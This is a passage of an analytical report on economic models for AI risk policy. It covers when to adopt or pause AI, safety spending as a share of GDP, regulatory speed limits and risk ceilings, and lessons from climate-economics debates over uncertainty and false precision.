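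In the last exercise, the planner chooses the length of the pause, and each year of waiting lowers the later hazard by about 10% or 20%. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but the best pause was zero in most cases. In August 2025, Houlden added a notice that the code behind these results had found local optima instead of global ones, and that corrected code gives non-zero optimal pauses in some cases.

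Pausing problems easily produce local optima, which are choices at least as good as their near neighbours but possibly worse than something further away. One example uses Jones's 2% hazard and 10% growth, with γ = 2, a 2% discount rate, 2% growth without AI, and a hazard that falls by 10% for each year of waiting. The AI is too dangerous to use at first and is still too dangerous after a pause of 5 or 10 years, so the planner leaves it off and welfare is exactly the same as with no pause. Only pauses longer than 15 years make any difference, and the best one lasts about 38 years. A program that starts at zero and tries slightly longer pauses will find no improvement and return zero as the best pause.

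The length of the best pause is also a poor guide to how much it raises welfare. In this example, the best pause lasts 38 years and raises welfare by 0.7%. Under logarithmic utility, it lasts 31 years and raises welfare by 25%.

The notice covers only the table of optimal pauses, but the six-month results may need checking too. A recalculation from the stated assumptions, with γ at 2 and a 2% discount rate, shows that a six-month pause that cuts the hazard to 0.9% raises welfare by about 0.2%. The post instead reports losses for the more curved utility functions. The planner would run this AI for less than three years, so the half-year delay itself sacrifices little welfare.

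We usually expect errors of this kind to make an estimate less accurate without changing the direction of the conclusion. Here the question was whether to pause at all, so a faulty search could get the direction wrong. The comparative statics proved earlier in the on-off model avoid this problem because they don't depend on a search.

### A speed limit for every way of learning

A regulator may not know whether an AI firm learns by waiting or by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy with the best worst-case guarantee across all mixtures of the two. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and compared with society, it cares less about the harm or more about the gains.

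The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. It updates the limit as it learns more.

The proof compares what any policy could guarantee with what this one does:

1. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no tax or rule can do better for society than the regulator's own plan. The value of that plan is therefore the most that any policy can guarantee.
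2. Under the speed limit, a firm that goes as fast as it may simply carries out the regulator's plan.
3. A firm may also choose to go more slowly, because it has bad news or expects some. Since the firm is keener on the technology than society is, anything that makes the firm hold back would make society want to hold back too. Going slower is then at least as good for society as the plan.

So the limit delivers at least the value of the regulator's plan for every way of learning and every type of firm in the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the limit is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The regulator therefore doesn't need to bind itself in advance. The result also holds if harms become easier to prevent with time, as long as they are no easier to prevent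 at a larger scale.

The third step depends on the assumptions about firms. If a firm were more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, it might hold back a technology that society wanted, and a cap can't make it go faster. The step could also fail if the regulator had secret information. It also assumes there is only one firm, so rivals don't affect its choices.

The guarantee holds whatever the firm's learning and preferences are, but it depends on the regulator's own beliefs. To calculate the limit, the regulator needs a probability that the technology is bad, a value for the benefits and harms at every scale, a discount rate, and an account of how its own information arrives. If the regulator's plan were the one in the irreversible column for learning by use, the first-period limit would be 69% of full use at a 20% chance of harm, 45% at 27%, and zero at 35%. Regulators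 who agreed about the theorem could therefore still set very different limits. The guarantee means that society does at least as well on average, by the regulator's own beliefs, as it would have with the regulator in charge. It doesn't imply that catastrophe is unlikely.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan studies more concrete promises. The regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no stage of development by more than a certain number of months, so that a rival can't take the lead. It has to keep both promises even though nobody knows how productive safety research is.

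Part of the result is general. Let h be the monthly hazard of running the final model without any safety knowledge, and c the ceiling, which is lower. Safety research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of h/c. Gan measures safety knowledge in logarithms, so the amount needed is log(h/c). If r is the most that a lab could learn in a month at some reference level of productivity, and a is actual productivity relative to that level, the lab can learn at most a · r a month. With T months available, including the permitted delay, both promises can hold only if

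a ≥ log(h/c) / (r · T)

No change in the timing of pauses or the order of research avoids this. If the regulator can't rule out that productivity, a, is close to zero, it can't guarantee any ceiling below h by any deadline. A worst-case guarantee therefore requires a numerical lower bound on a. Knowing that "more research lowers the risk" isn't enough, because that is true of every positive a, however small.

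The rest depends on the same scenario as before, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the reference level of productivity so that a year's pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 40%. At that level, the lab can learn at most 0.236 a month, and it has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. The final model's hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so log(h/c) is 4.05. Productivity must therefore be at least 4.05/(0.236 × 30), or 0.57 of the reference level.

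That condition isn't enough, because it assumes that the lab uses all its computing power for safety and none for building the model. Gan's plan from earlier includes both, with the lab doing safety research first and then following the original development path. If the first phase lasts a year, the lab's computing power quadruples in the meantime, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest continues to go to safety. Under this policy, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy would let the lab keep both.

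At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two, because the lab serves no customers until it finishes. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the full fitted level, a different version would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

The two thresholds move a good deal when the inputs change:

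| Change to the scenario | No policy works below | Gan's policy works from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Ceiling half as high | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 6 months of delay allowed | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 24 months of delay allowed | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Full-speed risk of 10%, same ceiling | 0.21 | 0.32 |

It follows from the general formula that a stricter ceiling or an earlier deadline requires more productive research. A regulator who was sure only that productivity is at least half the fitted value could keep both promises in just the last two rows.

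The gap between the thresholds also depends on whether early safety research still protects later models. In the basic scenario, Gan's policy needs 21% more productivity than the minimum. If half the safety knowledge becomes useless along the way, the policy needs 2.2 times the minimum, which is more than the fitted productivity.

The 8% risk comes from the simulation, and the promises alone allow a much higher one. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. To guarantee a low total risk, a regulator would have to limit the cumulative hazard over the whole period, and would still need a lower bound on productivity to promise a date.

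Regulators can avoid that requirement by giving up either the timetable or the ceiling on risk. If they fix how much computing power goes to safety research, the timetable holds, but the risk depends on how productive the research is. If they cap the monthly hazard without setting a deadline, the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. In the scenario, slowing development just enough to stay under the ceiling requires a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 at half of it and 52 at a quarter.

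## How firm is the finding that AI safety deserves at least one percent of GDP?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified", even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

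The strength of the claim has varied. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least 1% of GDP "optimal" in most scenarios, but by March the wording was "can be justified". That August, Jones presented slides concluding that a third of 1%, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. Jones told Gilson in 2026 that the exact number is unknown but is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The claim that spending should rise could be right even if the 1% figure is wrong.

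### The spending rule

The planner divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After T years, AI kills everyone with probability P(x), which falls as spending rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth V. The planner maximises

u(c) + (1 − P(x)) · βV, with c + x = y

where β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much utility as it gains, so u′(c) = −P′(x) · βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) · c gives

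s/(1 − s) = η · P · R

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, and η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. P is the risk still to be reduced, and R is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With η at 0.01 and P at 1%, values Jones considers cautious, the right side is 1.8%.

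Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so Jones also needs a formula for the risk. In this report's notation it is

P = P₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

P₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. ξ is the fraction of that avoidable share that a full year's GDP would remove. Spending a share s for T years uses up Ts years of GDP. In the baseline, P₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is 10 years and γ is 2. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Changing one input at a time gives:

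| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP | Avoidable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Money could remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 33% |
| Money could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of avoidable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of avoidable risk | 12.5% | 87% |
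| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 75% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 44% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 87% |

The curvature of utility, γ, matters much less here than in Jones's adoption models. With the value of life fixed, optimal spending is 18% of GDP if γ is 1 and 14% if it is 3. The planner gives up some of today's consumption to protect lives whose value is already set, so the value of enormous future wealth has little effect on the result.

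In this model, optimal spending always rises with the initial risk, the avoidable share of that risk and the value of life. But as the effectiveness of spending (ξ) increases from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, optimal spending first rises from 7.2% to 15.8% of GDP, then falls to 12.5%.

More effective research makes the first dollar worth more, but it also uses up the avoidable risk sooner, which reduces the value of later dollars. The first effect is stronger until spending has removed about 63% of the avoidable risk, so optimal spending peaks there. The baseline, at 67%, is just past the peak. At a ξ of 0.8, the planner removes 87% of the avoidable risk for less money than in the baseline. In this model, more effective safety research always makes the world safer, but it can justify either a larger or a smaller budget.

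### When is any spending worthwhile?

Jones also derives a break-even condition. Spending something is better than spending nothing roughly when

ξ · T · WTP > 1

WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of the lives endangered by the avoidable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years. The shorter remaining life and discounting together reduce the 180 years of consumption to about 120. The avoidable risk is half of 1%, so WTP is 120 × 0.005, or 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If ξ or φ were one-fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero.

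This condition is a weaker claim than the 15.8% figure, but the T in it looks like a mistake. T is included because ten years of spending buy ten times as much safety as one year, but they also cost ten times as much, and the March 2025 version appears to count only one year of the cost.

The recommended spending conflicts with Jones's other figures. Removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, a little more than one year's GDP per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs more than one and a half years' GDP and removes only a third of the risk.

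If the cost counts in every year, T drops out and the condition becomes ξ · WTP > 1. With baseline inputs, the left side is 0.3, so the planner should spend nothing. The approximation is a little too strict, but the exact value, 0.42, also fails. This correction is equivalent to dividing the initial risk by T. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. Large budgets can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the research more effective than Jones's baseline assumes.

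### What the simulations count

To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times. Each run drew the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and T from 5 to 20 years. Jones also did one set of runs that counted a future generation as large as the present one, and another that let the risk go up to 10%.

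| Simulations | Mean best spending | Zero is best | At least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The 65.1% is the probability that society should spend at least 1% of GDP only for someone who believes that the inputs fall within Jones's ranges and that every value in each range is equally likely. Nobody measured those ranges. The simulation draws the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so half of the runs have a risk above 1%, and only one in twenty has a risk below 0.1%.

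The share of draws in which zero spending is best changes a great deal if the risk is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as was true of the shutdown rule in Jones's first model. Half of the draws between 0.01% and 2% are then below 0.14%. The next table shows this share both under the published rule and with the cost counted in every year, keeping Jones's distributions for all the other inputs. The first two figures under the published rule are Jones's, and the rest are approximate.

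| How the initial risk is drawn | Zero is best, published rule | Zero is best, cost counted every year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 0% to 2% | 33% | 85% |
| Evenly, 0% to 10% | 13% | 50% |
| Evenly in logarithms, 0.01% to 2% | 66% | 95% |
| Evenly in logarithms, 0.01% to 10% | 53% | 84% |

Under the published rule, switching to logarithms is enough to change the result from spending at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds of runs to spending nothing in about two thirds of runs, although neither set of runs contains new evidence about AI.

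A government has to pick one budget without knowing the inputs, but the planner in each run knows them before picking the best budget. So even with the right distribution, the share of runs isn't enough to decide what a government should spend. The government should compare the cost with the benefit averaged over all the possibilities, and a few cases with a large benefit can outweigh many with none. In the third row of the table, zero is best in 66% of runs under the published rule, but the best single budget is about 4% of GDP. The best single budget is zero when the cost is counted every year and the risk is drawn evenly from 0% to 2%.

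### Two other arguments for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a fixed package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $646 billion if each is valued at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

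This calculation leaves a wide margin for error. With these cautious inputs, the package would pass even if it lowered the risk by 0.062 points. With a value of life of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, a reduction of 0.025 points would be enough.

But it provides little evidence on whether AI safety deserves 1% of GDP. The whole package costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, and over 90% of the itemised spending is for pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. The case for the pandemic measures can also draw on a historical record, which AI safety lacks. Shulman and Thornley point out that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, and that preventing a fifth of them would by itself justify the pandemic spending.

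The two papers also disagree about how far spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion, about 1.3% of one year's American GDP, would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same spending lowers it by 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth as much. Neither figure is a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five times higher.

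Growiec and Prettner get the largest estimates. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In every case they calculate, it is worth at least 12% of consumption a year to remove both a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if people survive, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

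Part of this comes from the high value of life in their utility formula. With v at 6, the 87.5% falls to 80% and the 12% to 7.5%, so the correction is modest under logarithmic utility. The larger problem is that these figures are what people would pay for guaranteed safety, which no one can provide. A patient might give up most of their income for a certain cure and still be right to refuse a treatment that doesn't work. To turn willingness to pay into a budget, Growiec and Prettner would need a measure of how effectively spending reduces risk, like Jones's ξ, but their model has no such term.

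### Does a higher risk always justify more spending?

In Jones's model, a greater risk of extinction justifies more spending on safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues the opposite, because people who expect extinction have less future to protect. Ordinary mortality matters less to someone who cares about descendants, since births replace deaths, but nothing replaces people after an extinction. Extinction risk therefore makes everyone more impatient, and the greater the risk, "the less incentive there is to invest in avoiding it".

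Whether this reverses Jones's result depends on what the spending achieves and whom the planner cares about. Suppose a safety programme would permanently remove a tenth of the yearly extinction hazard. The first column covers a selfish person whose ordinary mortality is 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The second covers someone who cares equally about every generation of a family of constant size, so only extinction ends what they value.

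| Extinction hazard per year | Years gained, selfish person | Years gained, family |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 11 |
| 2.5% | 1.05 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

As the hazard rises, the selfish person gains more from the programme until the hazard is about as large as ordinary mortality, and less after that. For the family, a higher hazard always makes the programme less valuable. The value doesn't fall this way in Jones's model because it assumes a one-time risk. The size of that risk doesn't affect how long the survivors' future is, so removing a given fraction of a larger risk is always worth more. The conclusion that more risk justifies more spending is robust to changes in the parameters of Jones's model, but it depends on when the danger ends.

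### What a life is worth and what a dollar buys

As Shulman and Thornley explain, agencies usually estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safer products or the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs, often for changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. An extinction risk of 1% is a hundred times larger and falls on everyone at once. Jones's rule accounts for one consequence of this, which is that giving up consumption hurts more as spending rises. It includes the loss of humanity's future only if the planner adds it, and adding a single generation nearly doubles the baseline budget.

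In *Comment on "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier proposed a much lower value per life. According to Gans's *i think we will be ok*, Chevalier derived a value of about $750,000 from what society spends on protection against asteroids. With that value, the recommended spending is zero at the baseline even under Jones's published rule. Asteroid budgets show what governments are willing to pay for this kind of protection, but if governments generally neglect rare catastrophes, a value based on their budgets will make that neglect look correct.

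Gans also objects that slowing AI down dramatically is the only way we currently know to deal with the risk from superintelligence. If so, the cost is mostly lost growth, and a larger research budget may not buy much. Jones's formula assumes that the first dollar does the most good and that later ones do steadily less. It doesn't allow for cases where spending achieves nothing until researchers make a breakthrough, or where a young field can't absorb money quickly. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Both figures have surely grown, but 1% of American GDP is about 6,000 times the 2020 spending estimate.

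We don't need a formula for effectiveness to calculate how much spending must reduce risk to be worthwhile. At $10 million a life, an extra $1 billion of American spending must save 100 lives in expectation. In a population of 330 million, that means lowering the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 3.3 million, or by about 1 in 250,000 at Chevalier's value. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade requires a much larger reduction, about 0.09 percentage points even at $10 million a life and without discounting. On Jones's baseline assumptions, which include an initial risk of 1%, this spending would lower the risk by 0.03 points. If the initial risk were 5%, it would lower the risk by 0.17 points.

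## When does a decision need a number and not only a direction?

In Jones's spending model, the best safety budget always rises with the risk. But a government that knows only this can't tell whether its present budget is too small. The result compares the best budgets at two levels of risk, so a government can use it to decide which way to revise a budget that was about right before news about the risk arrived. If the government doesn't know whether the old budget was right, it has to compare the benefit of spending another dollar on safety with the cost, which requires numerical estimates of both.

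The decision to adopt AI needs numbers even more. Jones's one-time gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below a cutoff, and nobody can calculate that cutoff from the direction of the effects alone.

Knowing the direction of each effect also isn't enough to settle a choice that has both good and bad effects. Suppose a safety rule would lower the one-time risk from 4% to 2%, but also cut growth under AI from 10% to 5% a year. With Jones's other inputs and no change in mortality, the rule raises expected welfare by 0.3% if γ is 2 and lowers it by 21% if γ is 1.

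### The disputed band

With 10% growth and no fall in mortality, the cutoffs in Jones's working paper are 35.0% for γ = 1.01, 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. Planners with any of these values accept a risk below 1.9% and refuse one above 35.0%, but they disagree about risks in between. If AI might also halve mortality, the disputed range extends up to 57.2%, the highest cutoff with the medical gains, but still starts at 1.9% because those gains might not come.

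The best-known estimates of the risk fall inside it. Growiec and Prettner report that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. They put AI's contribution in Toby Ord's estimate at about ten points. Here is what Jones's planner would do at these and other estimates:

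| Estimate of the risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Any of the three, if mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI's share on Metaculus) | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse | Adopt |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | Adopt | Refuse | Refuse | Adopt |
| 10% (Ord) | Adopt | Refuse | Refuse | Adopt |
| 16.2% (mean AI researcher, 2023) | Adopt | Refuse | Refuse | Adopt |

The second row is almost a tie at γ = 2, where a risk of 5% meets a cutoff of 4.9%.

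Closer agreement about the risk might not end the dispute. The middle 90% of answers from Kauk's language models span only 3.5% to 15.8%, yet that whole range lies inside the band. Agreement about medicine would do more to settle the dispute. If everyone accepted that a successful AI would halve mortality, the lowest of the three cutoffs would be 26.5%, above every estimate in the table. Someone who wants to change a planner's mind at a risk of 5% or 10% may therefore do better to argue about mortality than about γ.

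### Averaging over the unknowns

Bayesian decision theory has a standard way to act without knowing the inputs. The planner gives each possible set of inputs a probability, works out the expected welfare of each option under each set, averages the results using those probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. This produces a recommendation whenever the averages are finite, but it is easy to do wrongly.

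With a one-time risk, expected welfare falls linearly with the risk, so only the mean of the planner's probability distribution matters, provided that riskier AI isn't also more beneficial. The survey median is therefore a poor input. A planner who thought every AI researcher's answer equally credible would use the mean, which Kauk calculates as 16.2%, instead of the usually quoted median of 5%. At a 5% risk, the planner should adopt AI if γ is below about 1.98, but at 16.2% only if γ is below about 1.28.

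A planner may also be uncertain about how much AI will improve medicine. If γ is 2 and the risk is 10%, the planner should refuse AI if it does not change mortality and adopt it if it halves mortality. Averaging over the two cases, the planner should adopt AI if the chance that it halves mortality is above about 17%.

A yearly hazard is more complicated, because the probability of surviving T years, e^(−δT), curves as δ changes. Take Jones's two made-up hazards, 1% and 2%, and treat them as equally likely. Under logarithmic utility, there are three ways to get one answer out of them:

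| Method | Years of use |
|---|---|
| Average the two best running times, 40 and 0 | 20 |
| Find the best running time at the average hazard, 1.5% | 6.7 |
| Find the running time with the highest average welfare | 7.5 |

Only the last of these follows from Bayesian decision theory. It exceeds 6.7 because a long run is beneficial only if humanity survives it, and survival is more likely if the hazard was low all along.

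The gap can be very large. Suppose the two possible hazards are 0.1% and 2.9%, which also average 1.5%. The logarithmic planner now runs the AI for 940 years and accepts an 80% chance of extinction, because the gain is so large if the hazard is the lower one. With γ at 2, the planner stops after about one year. So a modeller who reports results only at the central estimate may leave out most of what matters for the decision.

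Averaging over γ raises a different difficulty. An average of two utility functions depends on how we scale one against the other. We can't infer that scale from a planner's choices, because multiplying all of the planner's utilities by ten leaves those choices unchanged.

Suppose we think γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and return to the gamble on 10% growth. Jones's formula makes an extra dollar worth the same under both utility functions at today's consumption, and averaging them then gives a cutoff of 24%. If we instead make an extra dollar worth the same at ten times today's consumption, the more cautious function (γ = 2) counts for ten times as much and the cutoff drops to 9%. At a hundred times today's consumption, it is 5%. Changing the scale doesn't change the preferences either function represents, and there is no agreed way to choose a scale, so anyone who reports an average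 over γ has to say which one they used and why.

### Recommending only what every input supports

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticizes governments and researchers for routinely hiding this kind of uncertainty behind exact predictions that rest on poorly supported assumptions. For example, the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that the American health care legislation of 2010 would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, although nobody could know how employers, insurers and patients would respond. Manski would rather see a range, even a wide one, and argues that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

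If the inputs are ranges, welfare is a range too, and a planner needs a rule for choosing. The economist Truman Bewley proposed one in 1986 in *Knightian Decision Theory*. In his theory, a person has a set of probabilities rather than a single one, and gives up the status quo for a new option only if the new option is better under every probability in the set. We can extend this test to the ranges for γ and mortality.

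This rule needs no weights or common scale for utility, and it doesn't assume knowledge we lack. But on Jones's inputs, it recommends adopting AI only when the risk is below 1.9% and refusing it only when the risk is above 57.2%, with no recommendation in between. If the risk could be anything from 0% to 70%, the range that covers the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers, the rule recommends neither option.

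Since people have to do something, they then default to the status quo. At a 10% risk, someone who regards a world without advanced AI as the status quo would refuse to adopt it, because adoption isn't better under every input. Someone who regards continued AI development as the status quo would refuse to stop it for the same reason. The two could agree on every number and on the rule, and disagree only about which side has to prove its case.

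Unanimity is more useful when one option is at least as good as another on every count. If two designs for an AI system promise the same benefits and one is less likely to cause extinction, every planner in Jones's model prefers the safer design. Manski recommends discarding an option when another is better under all the admissible assumptions, but doesn't think any one rule is correct for choosing among the rest. That seems right to me. Unanimity can shorten the list of options, but to choose from those that remain, someone has to defend a set of weights or admit that they are following the default.

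### A precedent in climate economics

Climate economists had a similar argument about fifteen years before Jones's paper. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up now to have one more unit in an uncertain future. In a simple two-period model, the answer is

E[M] = β · E[e^(−γY)]

where β discounts the future and Y is the growth of consumption between now and then, in logarithms. A catastrophe is a very negative Y. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread we know, the answer is finite. But we have to estimate the spread from limited data, and that makes extreme values of Y more likely than the bell curve suggests. As Y falls, its probability then shrinks only like a power of its size, while the value of extra consumption grows exponentially. The growth always wins in the end, so E[M] is infinite.

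Weitzman's model sets a floor under consumption that depends on λ, which measures how bad it would be to hit the floor. λ resembles the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation or even life on Earth. E[M] is the amount of present consumption people would give up for one more certain unit of future consumption. By the "dismal theorem", it grows without limit as λ does, however much data we have. Weitzman didn't conclude that people should give up everything, but any finite answer depends on λ, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

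In the paper's numerical example, γ is 2, λ is 1,000, and people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If λ is 100 instead, the same formula gives 33%.

Weitzman responded that although the size of the effect was hazy, "the qualitative direction of the policy advice is nevertheless quite clear", and he advised more caution about greenhouse gas emissions. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

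Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions beyond fat tails. In Nordhaus's simplified version, if the probability density of a collapse to consumption level c shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero, the expected value of extra consumption is infinite only when γ is at least 1 + k. Nordhaus estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5, using economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With k at 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than people normally show.

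That reply is weaker than it looks, because the corrected averages for γ in finance journals run from 2 to 7. National collapses may also be a poor guide to a worldwide one. But Nordhaus also objected that ice-core records seem to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail. He added that the standard utility formula implies people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny its chance of hitting Earth, which no society would do.

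Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem gives the value of extra consumption in a world that might collapse but contains no policy, so it doesn't show whether anyone could prevent the collapse. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would not affect which policy is best. So even the direction of Weitzman's advice depends on an assumption about what cutting emissions can achieve.

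Averaging over outcomes works only if someone can put sensible limits on both the best case and the worst. In Jones's models, the loss from extinction is finite because the value of life fixes how much people lose by dying. But when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), the gains have no limit. If the planner then gives even a one-in-a-million chance to a singularity with infinite consumption, the average value of adopting AI is infinite, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain death. When γ is 2, the same chance makes no visible difference to the 4.9% cutoff.

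### Pindyck's complaint about false precision

Robert Pindyck criticized the large "integrated assessment models" that combine climate science with economics. The US government used three of them to calculate the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) called the models "close to useless" for policy and said even this was generous, because they also mislead people about how much economists know.

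The main example is the damage function, which converts warming into lost GDP. In William Nordhaus's DICE model, warming of T degrees multiplies GDP by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²). No theory or data on large temperature changes supports the choice of T². Someone who expected damage to rise faster could use T³ instead and get a very different loss.

Many modellers deal with uncertainty by assigning probability distributions to π₁ and π₂ and running thousands of simulations. Pindyck objects that the distributions are as arbitrary as the formula. In earlier work, he took three plausible distributions for future warming, adjusted them to have the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different willingness to pay to avoid the warming. Jones's simulations of safety spending have the same weakness, since switching from an even spread of risks to a logarithmic one roughly doubles the share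 of runs in which zero spending is best.

Pindyck also thinks modellers have so much freedom that they can get almost any result they want and present their opinion as science. Small models are less open to this charge because they are easier to check. A reader can rework Jones's cutoffs with a calculator, but would find it harder to check a model with hundreds of equations, even if its inputs were at least as good.

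In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) defended climate models on practical grounds, arguing that regulators need a numerical value above zero for the social cost of carbon. An agency that compares the costs and benefits of a rule on power stations has to enter something for carbon, and leaving the entry blank has the same effect as entering zero. They suggested thinking of the official value as a process that keeps producing better estimates. They also compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgment, and found that each failed several of their criteria. One criterion was that courts shouldn't regard the number as "arbitrary and capricious".

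Pindyck accepted that governments need some basis for policy, but preferred to base it on expert opinion, perhaps combined with simple models that anyone can follow. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he recommends a simple sensitivity analysis of key parameters, which he considers more informative than simulations. So the two sides disagree less about whether to use numbers than about how complex the models behind them should be.

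Regulators of AI also need numbers. A safety rule that limits acceptable risk has to include a specific limit, and a budget has to include an amount. If one person refuses to supply these numbers, someone else will, possibly with less care.

### Numbers that people can check

Published numbers let other people find mistakes. Because the pausing results and their code could be checked, Houlden was able to announce that the code had found the wrong optimum. The error would have been much harder to notice if the post had said only that pauses are seldom worthwhile.

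Precise forecasts have the same advantage. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Anyone who had predicted only that governments would get stricter could have claimed to be right.

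Extinction forecasts are much harder to test. If humanity reaches 2100, that will favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance over one who gave it 10% by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Forecasts of smaller disasters can at least show who has good judgment about related events. For example, people will be able to score the forecast of the institute's median expert, who gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

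A number that is open to correction improves only if an institution acts on the corrections. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, the working group behind the official US estimate of this cost asked the National Academies in 2015 to review the estimate. Early in 2017, the reviewers recommended changes to the damage functions, the discounting and the presentation of uncertainty. That March, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports.

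### What a useful report would contain

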